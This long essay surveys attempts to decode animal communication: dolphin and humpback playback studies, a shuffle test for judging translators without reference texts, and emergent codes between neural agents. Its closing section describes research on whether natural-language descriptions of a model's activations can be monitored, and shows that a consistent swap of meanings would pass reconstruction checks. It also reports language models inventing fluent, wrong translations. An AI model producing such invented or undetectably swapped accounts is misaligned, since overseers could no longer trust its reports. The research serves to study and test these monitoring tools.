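Dolphins might recognize each other's whistles by shape, meaning how the pitch rises and falls, or by the caller's voice. Natural whistles contain both, so for a study published in 2006, researchers played synthetic whistles that kept the shape but lacked the voice. Dolphins still reacted strongly to the whistles of close relatives, which Scientific American's *Dolphins Name Themselves* reports as evidence that the shape identifies the caller.

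*What's in a voice?* tested in 2017 whether dolphins recognize callers by voice alone. Dolphins heard non-signature whistles, whose shapes did not identify the caller, from relatives and from unrelated dolphins they knew. In the 26 experiments free of possible problems, they turned their heads an average of 12.2 times for relatives and 14.4 times for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. This null result is fairly convincing because the same procedure had produced strong reactions to signature whistles, so the dolphins were able and willing to respond.

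Dolphins also copy each other's signatures. In 2013 Stephanie King and Vincent Janik played wild dolphins altered versions of their own signature whistle, a companion's and a stranger's. Graber reported in a Scientific American podcast that the dolphins routinely answered their own whistle with the same whistle, but answered a companion's only twice and never answered a stranger's. King told National Geographic that the results were "the first case of naming in mammals". The results at least show that a dolphin replies to copies of its own whistle, as one would expect if others use copies to call it.

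In a 2026 study in Shark Bay, Australia, Alice Bouchard, King and colleagues tested how a female dolphin's response to a signature whistle depends on whose whistle it is. They played the whistles of 11 males to 17 females, according to NDTV, and filmed the females with a drone. Shark Bay males work in alliances to keep a female close, sometimes for weeks, and may bite or hit her. Augliere (2026), in *How female dolphins know which males to avoid*, reports that females moved away more from the whistles of males who had done this often. Their response depended on a male's record with females in general, not only with the listener. Females that could become pregnant moved furthest.

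Every whistle in that experiment was a signature whistle, and responses depended on whose it was. A translation such as "I am dolphin 27" would miss what mattered most to the listener. But the researchers controlled only which whistle to play and not which males had a bad record, so some other trait that those males shared might explain the avoidance. King also suggests that females might avoid males they have already mated with.

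### The shared whistles of Sarasota

About half of the whistles that Sarasota dolphins make are not signatures. For years Sayigh's team regarded these as more or less random. While testing for voice cues with playbacks, they noticed that different dolphins answered with a similar whistle. *Five members of a mixed-sex group of bottlenose dolphins* (Jones, Daniels and colleagues, 2020) had already described one whistle type shared by five US Navy dolphins that had lived together for at least 21 years. Sayigh's team found sharing on a much larger scale, in a wild community of about 170 dolphins.

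The 2025 preprint *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types by wild dolphins* lists 22 shared types. At least 25 dolphins have produced NSWA, a run of sharp upward and downward sweeps, and at least 35 have produced NSWB, which has an unusual flat stretch.

To find out what the whistles do, the team plays them to free-swimming dolphins from an underwater loudspeaker. Drones film the dolphins' movements, and underwater microphones and suction-cup tags record any reply. As a control, the team also plays each dolphin its own signature whistle. The earlier report titled *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types* (Sayigh, Janik and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of trials. The Inertia, citing New Scientist, gives somewhat different counts from 2025.

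| Whistle played | Trials by 2024 | Response, 2024 | Response, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own signature | 21 | Approached in 76% of observed trials | 7 of 19 moved away |
| NSWA | 8 | Avoided in all 6 observed trials | 5 of 6 moved away |
| NSWB | 8 | Varied | Varied |

These numbers are so small that the change in the counts affects whether the result is statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a result this lopsided if the choice of whistle made no difference. That probability is about 7% for the 2025 counts, which is above the usual 5% threshold, and about 0.2% for the 2024 figures, even if every dolphin that did not approach its own whistle swam away. Both calculations treat the trials as independent, which they may not be if the same dolphins or recordings appear more than once.

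The choice of control is a further problem. A dolphin's own signature whistle attracts it, so NSWA could attract dolphins less than the control does without being an alarm. It might be a threat, or a whistle that dolphins make when they want to be left alone. The biologist Jason Bruck, who was not involved in the research, raised this difficulty in *Do these Florida dolphins have a language?* (Kemeny, 2025), asking of a dolphin that swims away, "did you offend it somehow?" Loudness can also drive dolphins away. *Dolphins use whistles to communicate in what scientists believe is specialized language* (2025) reports that in early trials dolphins fled from loud playbacks of any kind, and that the team then turned the volume down to natural levels.

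Sayigh suggests that NSWB is a query that dolphins make when they hear something unexpected. The best evidence is that two allied males, swimming together, answered with NSWB when the team played them their own signature whistles. Dolphins' varied responses to hearing NSWB are weaker evidence. The team expected males to investigate more readily than mothers with calves, but almost any response would fit a query, and would also fit many other functions. Predicting in advance which dolphins will approach would make the idea easier to test.

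Sayigh describes the findings more cautiously than some of the publicity does. The Jeremy Coller Foundation's *Researchers Awarded $100,000 for Identifying First Evidence of Possible Language-like Communication* (2025) announced that the whistles could work like words, "with mutually understood, context-specific meaning". Sayigh told EcoWatch that the team had "only suggested" the whistles might be word-like, that this was "only a hypothesis at this stage", and that they had tested only two types. In April 2026 she said on Science Friday's *When a dolphin whistles, what does it mean?* (2026) that she does not use the term "language" for dolphin communication.

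By then her main conclusion was that no shared whistle gets the same response from every dolphin. She compares it to hearing one's name called, which has a different effect on someone who is alone, on the way to eat or just out of an argument. That is plausible, and it means researchers need many more trials. If they can distinguish three responses (approach, avoid and ignore), testing in one situation can sort 22 whistle types into only three groups. Testing in three situations gives up to 27 combinations of responses, enough in principle to tell all 22 types apart. The 2024 report describes 37 trials, but ten trials of every whistle in each of the three situations would take 660.

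### Twenty minutes with a humpback whale

*Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence* (McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) describes the humpback playback that Rendell refused to call a conversation. In August 2021, in southeast Alaska, the team broadcast a "whup", a call humpbacks probably use to keep in contact. They had recorded it the day before from a group of nine whales. After three broadcasts, an adult female named Twain answered. Over 20 minutes, the team played the recording 38 times, and Twain called 36 times from about 100 metres away.

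The microphones picked up no whups in the 20 minutes before or after, so the broadcasts almost certainly prompted Twain's. Observers on deck, who could not hear what was playing, noted her behaviour. The team later divided the encounter into three phases, named engagement, agitation and disengagement. Twain called fastest in the first phase, gave three wheezy or forceful blows in the second, and swam away in the third. Such blows suggest excitement or agitation in humpbacks.

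The researchers also found that the delays before Twain's calls matched those of the preceding broadcasts more often in the first phase than in the second. They took this as a sign that she was actively taking part. But the researchers were adjusting the timing of the broadcasts to her calls, which may have produced part of the match. If Twain had called at a steady pace and the researchers had kept time with her, the delays would have matched without any effort on her part.

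The design also could not show what the whup meant to Twain, because the team played one recording to one whale, with no other sound for comparison. On other days the team tried 15 older recordings of whups, and no whale interacted with any of them. McCowan and colleagues speculate that the successful call came from one of Twain's companions or from Twain herself, but she may also just have been unusually curious.

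Rendell acknowledged in The Conversation that the study showed such playbacks were possible. McCowan and colleagues call their results preliminary and think the whale may have lost interest because they could change only the timing of the playbacks. They recommend a system that also alters the sound itself in response to the animal. This would hold a whale's attention better, but the results would be harder to interpret because the signal and the whale's behaviour would each affect the other. Researchers could address this by having the computer choose at random among several suitable replies.

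### Changing one feature at a time

Natural calls differ in many ways at once. NSWA and NSWB have different shapes, and dolphins may also make them at different pitches and volumes. If dolphins respond differently to the two, researchers can't tell which feature they are using. With an altered or synthetic call, a researcher can change one feature and keep the rest. The synthetic signature whistles of 2006 removed the caller's voice but kept the whistle's shape, and Suzuki's reversed calls changed only the order.

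Generative models could make many matched pairs, such as a- and i-codas with the same timing, but an animal may react to the artificial quality of the sound instead of the difference between the calls. To test for this, researchers can pass a natural call through the model without altering the feature and use the result as the control. If the animal ignores the control as well as the altered call, the model isn't ready for playback experiments.

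The dolphin studies of 2025 and 2026 have not isolated features in this way. The Shark Bay team played recordings, and Sayigh's team compared whole whistle types. For sperm whales, WhAM's codas may not yet be good enough to use.

### When nothing happens

An animal that seems to ignore a playback may have had no reason to act, may not have heard the sound, or may have responded in a way nobody measured. The loudspeaker may also have reproduced the sound poorly. McCowan and colleagues' equipment did so below 200 Hz, which affected the lower part of the whup.

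Small samples make this worse. If eight dolphins in a row ignore a whistle, the true response rate could still be as high as 31%, because at that rate eight in a row would ignore it about 5% of the time. For calls that normally get no visible response, habituation or a trained task like the zebra finches' is a better method.

Each trial also changes how the animals respond to later ones. A monkey that hears repeated leopard alarms with no leopard will learn to ignore the loudspeaker, and possibly the caller whose voice it plays. Suzuki and colleagues tested for this in tits and found no sign that the order of trials mattered. In a community as small as Sarasota's, the team cannot easily replace dolphins that have grown used to the experiments.

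### Risks to the animals

An animal loses feeding time when it responds to a false alarm, and if it learns to ignore alarms, a real threat may do it more harm. The social effects are harder to judge. Bouchard said that some Shark Bay females "freaked out" on hearing certain males. In Sarasota, a juvenile male heard his mother's signature whistle from a loudspeaker 148 times in 15 minutes and answered each time with his own. This is striking evidence that the whistle mattered to him, but it also means that he spent that time answering a recording as if his mother were calling.

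Researchers in the United States need a federal permit for this kind of work, and some teams follow stricter rules of their own. *Bidirectional Interactions With Humpback Whale Singer Using Concrete Sound Elements* describes playbacks to singing humpbacks off La Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, under a charter for approaching marine mammals responsibly. The boat stopped 300 metres from the whale with its engine off, and nobody entered the water. A trained observer watched for signs of disturbance, such as the whale stopping its song, breathing at a different rate or moving away.

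Twain breathed differently and then moved away. The two people controlling the sound in Alaska did not know how she was behaving at the surface, and the broadcasts continued through the phase that the team later named agitation. This blinding made the data more trustworthy, but it also kept them from reacting to signs of distress. An observer who can see the whale and stop the experiment, but who has no say in which sound comes next, would allow a response to distress while keeping the choice of sounds blind.

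Playback to sperm whales carries a further risk. The whales seem to learn their codas from each other, so a synthetic coda with a mistake in it could in principle spread. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a team could reduce the risk by playing each altered coda only a few times, to few whales. They could also record the group afterwards to check whether any whales had picked it up.

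## Can a translation be checked without the animals?

Playback is slow and can disturb the animals. Male sperm whales, for example, have broken off their dives on hearing killer whale calls. It would therefore be useful to know whether a translator works before playing anything to the animals. In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) argue that the English output alone may be enough to judge a translator, provided the animals' communication system is complex. All three had also worked on the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues about when a program could learn to translate from recordings.

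A translation between human languages is usually checked by comparing it with a reference translation by someone who knows both languages, but nobody can write a reference translation for sperm whales.

### Fluent inventions

Without a reference translation, the obvious check is whether the output makes sense, but this can fail because a language model that can't read a text may make up a translation. Paradise and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia article in Santali, a language of eastern India, about a disused railway line in the city of Patna. Asked to translate its first six paragraphs, GPT-3.5 produced an essay on indigenous people living in harmony with wild animals. GPT-4 described the Sarna religion and included census figures. Only GPT-5 wrote about a railway. The first two translations were clumsy, but a reader who doesn't know Santali couldn't tell that they were about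 the wrong subject.

A program that scores translation quality without a reference can give bad translations high scores too. When Paradise and colleagues had a language model score whole articles this way, it rated GPT-4o-mini above GPT-5. More than 94% of each model's translations scored at least 90 out of 100. Yet many of GPT-4o-mini's high-scoring translations got 0 when compared with the English version of the article.

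### How the shuffle test works

Paradise and colleagues make invention harder by having the model translate one segment at a time, such as a paragraph, a sentence or one animal's turn in an exchange. A model given a whole article can invent a consistent story, but a model given a single paragraph has no access to what it invented for the one before.

When GPT-3.5 translated the railway article this way, its output moved from forest fires to a Santal uprising and ended with fables about a thirsty crow and a man who outwits a tiger. GPT-4's translation began with a famine and later described a festival at which people who break a rule turn into turtles. All six paragraphs of GPT-5's translation were about the railway.

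A second language model, the judge, then sees the translated segments in their original order and in a shuffled order, and picks the one that makes more sense. The score is the share of these comparisons that the original order wins:

S = (1/K) Σ w<sub>k</sub>,

where K is the number of shuffled orders and w<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the original beats the k-th of them and 0 if it loses. Some judges favour whichever text comes first, so Paradise and colleagues ask about each pair twice, with the texts swapped, and average the two answers. A judge that always picks the first text then gives a score of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing.

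Suppose a translator renders three turns as "Where are you?", "By the reef" and "Stay there, I'm coming." Three turns have five other possible orders. The judge might prefer the original to four of them but not to the one that starts "By the reef. Where are you?", which also makes sense if the first animal is giving its own position. The original wins four of the five comparisons, so the score is 0.8. Six paragraphs have 719 other orders, too many to try, so the experiments used ten random ones for each text.

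### The experiments with human and invented languages

To choose a judge, Paradise and colleagues tested fifteen language models on the opening paragraphs of 100 English Wikipedia articles, with no translation involved. Each model had to tell the real order from a shuffled one. GPT-3.5 was right 61% of the time and GPT-5 96%, so GPT-5 became the judge. Even a perfect translation of these articles would therefore score about 0.96.

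The same fifteen models then translated 100 articles, ten in each of ten languages with small Wikipedias. For comparison, GPT-4 scored every translation from 0 to 100 against the English version of the article. Across all 1,500 translations, the correlation between the two scores was 0.54. It was 0.96 when the researchers averaged each translator's scores over all the articles, and 0.86 when they averaged by language instead.

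Part of the rise comes from averaging out noise. If the original order would win 70% of the time over many shuffles, ten shuffles will often give a score as low as 0.55 or as high as 0.85. The English articles are also not exact translations of the originals, which adds noise to the comparison. *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a study of speech translation, similarly found that other automatic scores were poor at ranking translations of a single passage but reliable for comparing whole systems.

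The 0.96 is still less impressive than it looks. The fifteen translators ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and newer models tend to be better at most things, so many measures of ability would rank them in roughly the same order. Someone training a whale translator would need to choose between versions of nearly equal quality, which the experiment didn't test.

The second experiment used languages much further from English. GPT-5 invented ten species, each with a culture and a language. The speakers of one, Sidiku, are minds split into as many as 64 stone shards that converse by small earthquakes. The test's scores had a correlation with the reference scores of 0.78 by translator and 0.94 by language. This is some evidence that the test can work on strange subject matter.

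But each translator received a description of the language and culture that was at least 67,000 characters long, and nobody has such a description for whales. GPT-5 also wrote the texts and their reference translations, was one of the translators tested, and judged the shuffles. It identified the original order of its own reference translations 94% of the time, but real whales might not order a conversation the way GPT-5 would.

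### Wrong translators that would pass

Even a perfect translation gets a bad score, 0.5, if the code is simple, as Paradise and colleagues acknowledge. If a vervet gives three eagle alarms in a row, the translation is "eagle" three times, which reads the same in any order. The test therefore can't help with most of the small repertoires that biologists understand best.

Wrong translators that score well are a bigger worry. Paradise and colleagues acknowledge that if every segment began with a number that went up by one each time, a translator that translated only the numbers correctly could get a perfect score. They reply that anyone who looked at the output would spot this. That is true of numbers, but a translator that tracked position in a less obvious way would be harder to detect.

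Suppose whales mark the start and end of an exchange with particular codas, and a translator renders the first as "hello", the last as "goodbye" and everything between as "I found some squid". In a ten-turn exchange, a random shuffle leaves the greeting first and the farewell last only one time in 90. A judge that always prefers a conversation starting with "hello" and ending with "goodbye" would therefore pick the original order about 99% of the time. That is a higher rate than for genuine English articles, although the translator has learned nothing about the eight middle turns and may be wrong about the other two. Someone reading the output wouldn't notice the problem, because people expect conversations to start with a greeting.

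Translating turn by turn doesn't prevent this, since the clue to a coda's position is in the coda itself. The durations of sperm whale codas, for example, tend to drift in one direction, so a translator could turn longer and longer codas into "I'm a little tired", "I'm tired" and "I'm exhausted". It could equally turn them into statements about growing hunger or increasing depth. All three translations could score well, but at most one is right.

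The railway article shows that an ordinary mistake can also go undetected. GPT-5 translated it twice, once whole and once by paragraph. In one version the track was scarcely used from July 2004, and in the other, work on a new track began in July 2005. At least one of these must be wrong, but both dates come after the events of 1990 in the previous sentence, so the history still reads in order. Wikipedia articles are also unusually easy to put in order, because they open by defining their subject and often proceed by date.

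A stricter version of the test could catch the greeting translator. Researchers could replace the fifth turn, instead of shuffling the turns, with a fifth turn of about the same duration from another exchange between the same whales on the same day. The greeting translator would output "I found some squid" either way, so the judge would have to guess. A translator that had picked up the real topic should do better, because the borrowed turn would usually be about something else. Even this test wouldn't reveal a translator that wrote "squid" for "octopus" throughout.

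The test also assumes the exchange has turns to put in order. Sperm whales often click over each other, and if Rendell is right that codas are more like a chorus, a good description of them might not read as a conversation. Translating each turn alone also discards the context, which green monkeys seem to need to interpret a call.

### What a budget buys

Paradise and colleagues also argue that researchers may learn more for their money by observing animals than by experimenting on them. They imagine a program that picks, from a family of candidate translators, the one with the lowest loss on its observations. The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly a translator does. With 99% probability, the chosen translator's true loss exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

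√( 2εc · ln(100·|F|) / n ).

Here n is the number of interactive experiments the whole budget would buy, ε is the cost of one observation divided by the cost of one experiment, and |F| is the number of candidates. The observers spend only 1/c of the budget.

In their example, an observation costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, and the observers spend a quarter of the budget. If the whole budget would pay for 1,000 playback trials, a quarter of it pays for 600,000 observations. If each trial gives a yes or a no, 1,000 trials have 2<sup>1000</sup> possible outcomes, so a learner that relies on them can end up with at most 2<sup>1000</sup> different translators. With that many candidates, the formula gives a gap of about 0.05. The observers' translator would be almost as good as the best one the experimenters could have found, at a quarter of the cost.

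The result depends heavily on the price of an observation. Recording sound with a fixed microphone is cheap, but recording a coda with a known caller, depth and activity requires a tag, a drone and someone who knows the whales. If each such observation costs 1/24 as much as a playback trial, the same money buys 6,000 observations and the gap grows to about 0.48, which guarantees very little. The formula also requires independent observations, and thousands of codas from one family on one afternoon are far from independent.

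A more basic assumption is that somebody can calculate the loss. The formula works for any loss between 0 and 1, including one that rewards the wrong thing. With a loss based on the shuffle test, the program might well choose the translator that outputs "hello" and "goodbye".

Paradise and colleagues suggest that interaction could still be especially useful in several cases, including learning fine distinctions. Their appendix uses the example of learning what temperature counts as "warm". A learner that can ask about any temperature halves the uncertain range with each question, so ten questions narrow it about a thousandfold. A learner that has to wait for random examples needs roughly a thousand of them to reduce its error to one in a thousand. They add that this advantage largely disappears in more complicated problems. But finding an animal's boundary between two similar calls is a simple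 threshold problem like the temperature example, so a series of synthetic calls can locate it in the same way.

They also make an exception for counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if something had been different. This exception covers what playback experiments test, which is most of what field biologists want to know.

*Animal cognition and the evolution of human language* describes an old dolphin experiment that shows how observation can mislead. One dolphin saw a signal for the left or right paddle, and its partner had to press the correct paddle first for both to get food. The pair succeeded even when they couldn't see each other, so the first dolphin seemed to be telling its partner which paddle to press. But when the researchers swapped the dolphins' roles, the pair failed completely. When they changed which paddle went with which signal, the dolphins had to relearn the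 task from scratch. The partner had apparently learned by trial and error to treat sounds the first dolphin happened to make as cues. A translator trained on the early sessions could have interpreted those sounds as "press the left one" and matched the partner's behaviour almost every time.

### What each side would accept

Nobody appears to have used the shuffle test on an animal translator yet. Recent programs that put animal signals into words have relied on human labels instead. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meow-Omni 1*, trained a model to infer a cat's intention from video, sound and motion sensors. It chose the right answer from four options 71% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Eight specialists in cat behaviour had checked the test examples, many of which combined parts of different recordings that shared a label. *Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) used an algorithm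 to label the emotion in 42,553 pet sounds, then had two language models and one expert check a sample. Both studies measured agreement with people or other programs, and neither checked its results against the animals' own responses.

Field biologists want translations checked against the animals' responses. The Coller Dolittle prize rules require a measurable response, so a perfect shuffle score could not win on its own. When Julie Elie won in 2026, the philosopher Jonathan Birch, one of the judges, praised her in the Jeremy Coller Foundation's announcement for asking the finches themselves whether she had the meanings right.

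An animal's response to a signal doesn't settle its translation either. Pilcher describes a study of dogs whose owners use buttons that play recorded words. Many of the dogs looked towards the door when they heard "outside", no matter who pressed the button, and even when the owner spoke the word instead. Critics replied that this doesn't show what the word means to the dog, just as looking up doesn't show what an eagle alarm means to a vervet. The biologists' test is more useful for ruling out a false translation than for choosing among several that predict the same behaviour.

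The two sides disagree less than the 2025 paper's title suggests. The paper claims only that interaction may be unnecessary in the early stages of learning to translate. David Gruber, one of its authors, also co-wrote the 2024 paper on codas, in which Sharma and colleagues wrote that research on what codas mean will require interactive playback with wild whales. *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* recommends unsupervised methods as a source of ideas, as long as experiments on the animals follow.

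If a translator scored high on the stricter test and beat one given only the position and duration of each coda, that would be a good reason to take it seriously. The score should not persuade a biologist that the translation is right, but it could help decide what to test. If one translator that passed translates long codas as "I'm tired" and another as "I'm deep", the depth recorded by the whales' tags might rule out the second without any playback. To test the first, biologists would have to predict what a listening whale does differently when its companion is tired, then play codas through a loudspeaker to check.

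## How far the precedent holds for codes invented by artificial agents

Methods for decoding animal communication would be easier to trust if researchers could first test them on systems whose internal workings they can inspect. Artificial agents that develop their own message codes, a process known as emergent communication, are one candidate.

The standard experiment is a referential game, a descendant of the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In the version in *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018), two neural networks, a speaker and a listener, see the same two photographs, for example of a beaver and a bayonet. Only the speaker knows which one is the target. It sends one of 100 symbols, which have no meaning at the start, and the listener picks a photograph. If the listener picks the target, both networks get a reward of 1.

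At first both agents are guessing. Suppose the speaker sends symbol 37 for the beaver and the listener happens to pick correctly. Training then makes both choices a little more likely next time. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, write the speaker's loss in a similar game as

L = −R log p,

where p is the probability the speaker gave to the symbol it sent, and R is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. After a success, training lowers the loss by raising p. After a failure the loss is already zero, so the speaker doesn't change. Over many rounds the agents settle on habits that win the game, and nothing in the formula requires those habits to make sense to a person.

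### What the symbols stand for

Bouchacourt and Baroni tested whether agents playing a game with photographs grouped them by the objects they showed, such as beavers or bayonets, as a person listing the agents' symbols would probably assume. For every pair in a large collection of photographs, they measured how similar each network's internal representations of the two were. The speaker's similarities matched the listener's almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, but each correlated only 0.33 with the similarities between the image features the agents had received. Two photographs of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 in the image features to −0.27 in the speaker's representations, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

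Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image features with random numbers, which depict nothing. The agents still won 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A second pair of agents had trained on a harder game, meant to force them to use concepts, in which the speaker and listener saw different images of the same kind of thing, such as two different beavers. This pair won 87% of the time on random numbers, slightly more often than on their own game (83%). When the researchers swapped which of two random inputs was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The speaker therefore seems to have used symbols to mark some difference between the two inputs, as "the brighter one" would, rather than to name what was in either.

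*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents could win such games by sending hashes, short codes computed from very low-level features of the image, perhaps even its pixels. It then looks for changes to the game and to the agents' vision that would encourage them to communicate what the picture shows.

Later agents' codes have sometimes matched human categories more closely. Levy and colleagues tested one agent-invented code on photographs that each showed a single kind of object. For 67% of the messages, more than half of the photographs that prompted the message belonged to one broad group, such as animals. For 23%, more than nine-tenths did. One likely reason is that the speaker saw only the target, so it couldn't describe how the target differed from the alternatives.

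Dividing an agent's message into units is as hard as dividing birdsong, even though the symbols arrive already separated. In *The Grammar of Emergent Languages*, van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues (2020) had agents describe simple objects of three shapes, three colours and two sizes, then fed the messages to programs that infer a grammar from unlabelled text. For messages of up to five symbols, the best grammars accepted any string of the right length, so the programs had found no structure. With ten symbols and a vocabulary of 27, the inferred grammar accepted 96% of messages that had not been used to infer it, but only 1% of random strings.

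The longer messages also reused the same groups of symbols. With a vocabulary of 13, the grammar needed about 79 groups, compared with 137 after the researchers shuffled the symbols within the messages and 169 for random messages. But nearly every symbol formed its own class, and no class resembled nouns. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the symbols may be more like letters than words. Similarly, humpback song fitted Zipf's law better once researchers had joined single sounds into larger units.

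### The longest messages for the commonest things

Experiments with agents also cleanly test whether a working code has to follow the law of abbreviation. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) gave a speaker 1,000 inputs, of which the most common came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousandth as often. The speaker could send up to 30 symbols, and the listener had to name the input. The analysis kept only pairs of agents that were right for more than 99% of inputs.

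Unlike people, these agents used messages close to the maximum length for almost everything, and the longest messages for the most common inputs. The table gives average lengths with an alphabet of 40 symbols, weighted by how often each input or word occurs.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |
| Arabic | 3.1 |
| English | 3.7 |
| Agents with a penalty for length | 7.2 |
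| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Agents without a penalty | 29.4 |

Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener. Before any training, speakers produced messages like those of a monkey at a typewriter, with no preference for long ones. But untrained listeners represented the long messages of trained speakers as further apart than short ones, which made them easier to tell apart. The speaker paid nothing for extra symbols, so nothing held it back. The researchers then added a cost to the training loss,

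L′ = L + α|m|,

where |m| is the length of the message and α sets how much each symbol costs. With α at 0.5, common inputs got shorter messages and the law of abbreviation appeared. When the cost was too high, the agents never managed to agree on a code. A follow-up, *LazImpa* (2020), got an efficient code by combining a "lazy" speaker, which avoids long messages, with an "impatient" listener, which tries to guess early.

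This is strong support for treating the law of abbreviation as a sign of effort. The first set of agents did not follow the law, although their messages identified the input almost every time. Every extra sound takes effort for a whale holding its breath, which may be why animals are closer to people on this measure than agents are. Chaabouni and colleagues cite a large survey of human and animal communication that found no significantly anti-efficient system. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) says that agents' codes still differ from human language in length and compositionality, and calls closing the gap an active research problem.

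### Messages the listener ignores

A classifier can find information in a call even if no animal uses that information. The clearest demonstration comes from artificial agents, because researchers could alter every message and see what changed. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) had two agents play a game in which they exchanged messages, then each chose an action. The rewards depended on both choices and changed every round, and both agents could see them.

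One agent appeared to announce what it was about to do. Lowe and colleagues measured this with the mutual information between the agent's message m and its own next action a,

I = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ],

which is zero if the message says nothing about the action. It was clearly above zero, and higher than for random messages. They call this positive signalling. For positive listening, the message has to change what the other agent does.

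To test whether agents were listening, the researchers paused each game, substituted every possible message in turn, and recorded how the other agent's choice probabilities changed. Changing the message made practically no difference in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. The researchers also trained new agents while replacing every message with a random one before it arrived. Each agent's original messages still predicted its own actions about as well as before (0.198 against 0.202 in the two-action game), even though the other agent never received them.

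The messages were a by-product of the agents' architecture. The same inner layers of the network produced both the action and the message, so the message carried a trace of the action. When separate networks produced the two, the figure fell to 0.028. The listener didn't need this trace, because it could already infer about as much from the table of rewards.

WhaleLM can predict from codas what whales will do next, which is the same kind of evidence as the positive signalling here. Unlike these agents, whales expend effort to produce a signal, so evolution would tend to remove signals that never had any effect. But this argument applies to codas in general and doesn't show that any particular feature of them has an effect.

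*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, discusses the distinction and recommends measuring the causal influence of messages on the receiver. Agents can pass this test, and *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) reports a listener whose choices were highly sensitive to the messages it received. In the basic referential game, there is little doubt that the listener uses the messages, since it would do no better than chance if it ignored them.

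### Translating an invented code into English

In Levy and colleagues' game, a speaker saw one photograph and sent a message of six symbols from a set of 64. The listener had to find that photograph among ten. The researchers ran four versions of the game, choosing the nine wrong photographs differently in each, and then tried to translate the messages into English.

They started with a model trained on a large body of English text. They then used back-translation to train it further on the agents' messages and human-written captions of the photographs, with no message paired with a caption. They compared each translation with all five human captions of the photograph and kept the best BLEU score.

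| Wrong photographs, when the target is a giraffe | Listener correct | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 80% | 6.9 |
| One from each of nine other categories | 78% | 9.2 |
| From the same broad group, such as cows | 77% | 6.1 |
| From the same category, so more giraffes | 71% | 7.4 |

These scores are low compared with unsupervised translation between closely related human languages, which can score above 20. The same method scored 5.7 on Chinese captions of similar photographs, though it had only about a quarter as many captions to learn from. It translated a caption about two zebras strolling on grassland as "a herd of elephants". The better translations from the agents' code got the main subject right but missed details. One changed a woman on a tennis court to a man, and another changed a table with a laptop and a monitor to "a table with a laptop and a mouse". Levy and colleagues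 think the translator adds such extra details because it has learned how long a caption usually is.

The code was easiest to translate when the wrong photographs came from different categories. Levy and colleagues suggest that this game pushed agents to encode the kind of object, which captions also mention. The game with cows and giraffes produced the most varied messages and the worst translations. Telling one giraffe from another produced the simplest code, perhaps because camera angle or background was enough, although Levy and colleagues had expected it to require the richest. The ranking of the middle two games is uncertain because each game had only three codes.

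The experiment shows that a varied code can be hard to translate, but this does not count against Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, which predicts that complexity makes a language easier to translate. In their network model, complexity means that each item takes part in many connected facts, whereas a message about one photograph has few connections to any other message.

The conditions were also about as favourable as possible, because the captions described the same photographs that the agents' messages were about. For sperm whales, the equivalent would be a library of English descriptions of everything the whales click about. Translation can fail without this kind of match, even between French and English.

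As a baseline, Levy and colleagues scored translations of messages from untrained agents, which got 0.07. Those translations contained no sequences of words from the training captions, so they probably weren't fluent, which makes the baseline easy to beat. A harder comparison would score each translation against the captions of a different photograph. "A man on a court with a tennis racket" will share some phrases with the captions of many photographs, and the researchers' figures don't show how much of the 9.2 comes from chance overlap.

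### Descriptions of what a model is computing

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) includes a control of this kind in its study of a different translation problem. When a language model processes text, it represents its current state as activations, long lists of numbers that people can't read. A natural language autoencoder tries to translate them into English using two networks. The verbaliser describes an activation in a short text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The paper treats this as a referential game, with the verbaliser as speaker and the reconstructor as listener.

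A good reconstruction doesn't show that the English is true. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "copyright" for trademark and "trademark" for copyright, and the reconstructor read the words the same way round. Every activation would come back just as accurately. In symbols, if V is the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and σ any consistent swapping of texts, then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V.

The swap cancels out, so no score based on reconstruction can detect it. Back-translation has the same blind spot, as the *vier* error showed. (Denamganaï's networks first learn from English explanations, so they have much less freedom than agents that start from meaningless symbols.)

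Denamganaï therefore tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. The test used 96 conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with AI models. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, processed each conversation to produce the activation. It also wrote short true accounts of the conversation and up to eight false versions of each account, with one or two claims changed. A judge model read the verbaliser's description and chose the account that fitted it. The score is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

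The judge scored 0.615. Denamganaï then gave it descriptions from the wrong conversations, and it still scored 0.563, because the accounts themselves contained clues. This shuffled-evidence floor, and not 0.5, is the right starting point. The gain is the share of the remaining distance that the correct description covers:

(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) ≈ 12%.

For Gemma-3-12B, another open model, the gain was about 25%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained more than 90%. The descriptions were much better at identifying which conversation an activation came from. The judge scored 0.857 for Qwen when the false accounts came from other conversations.

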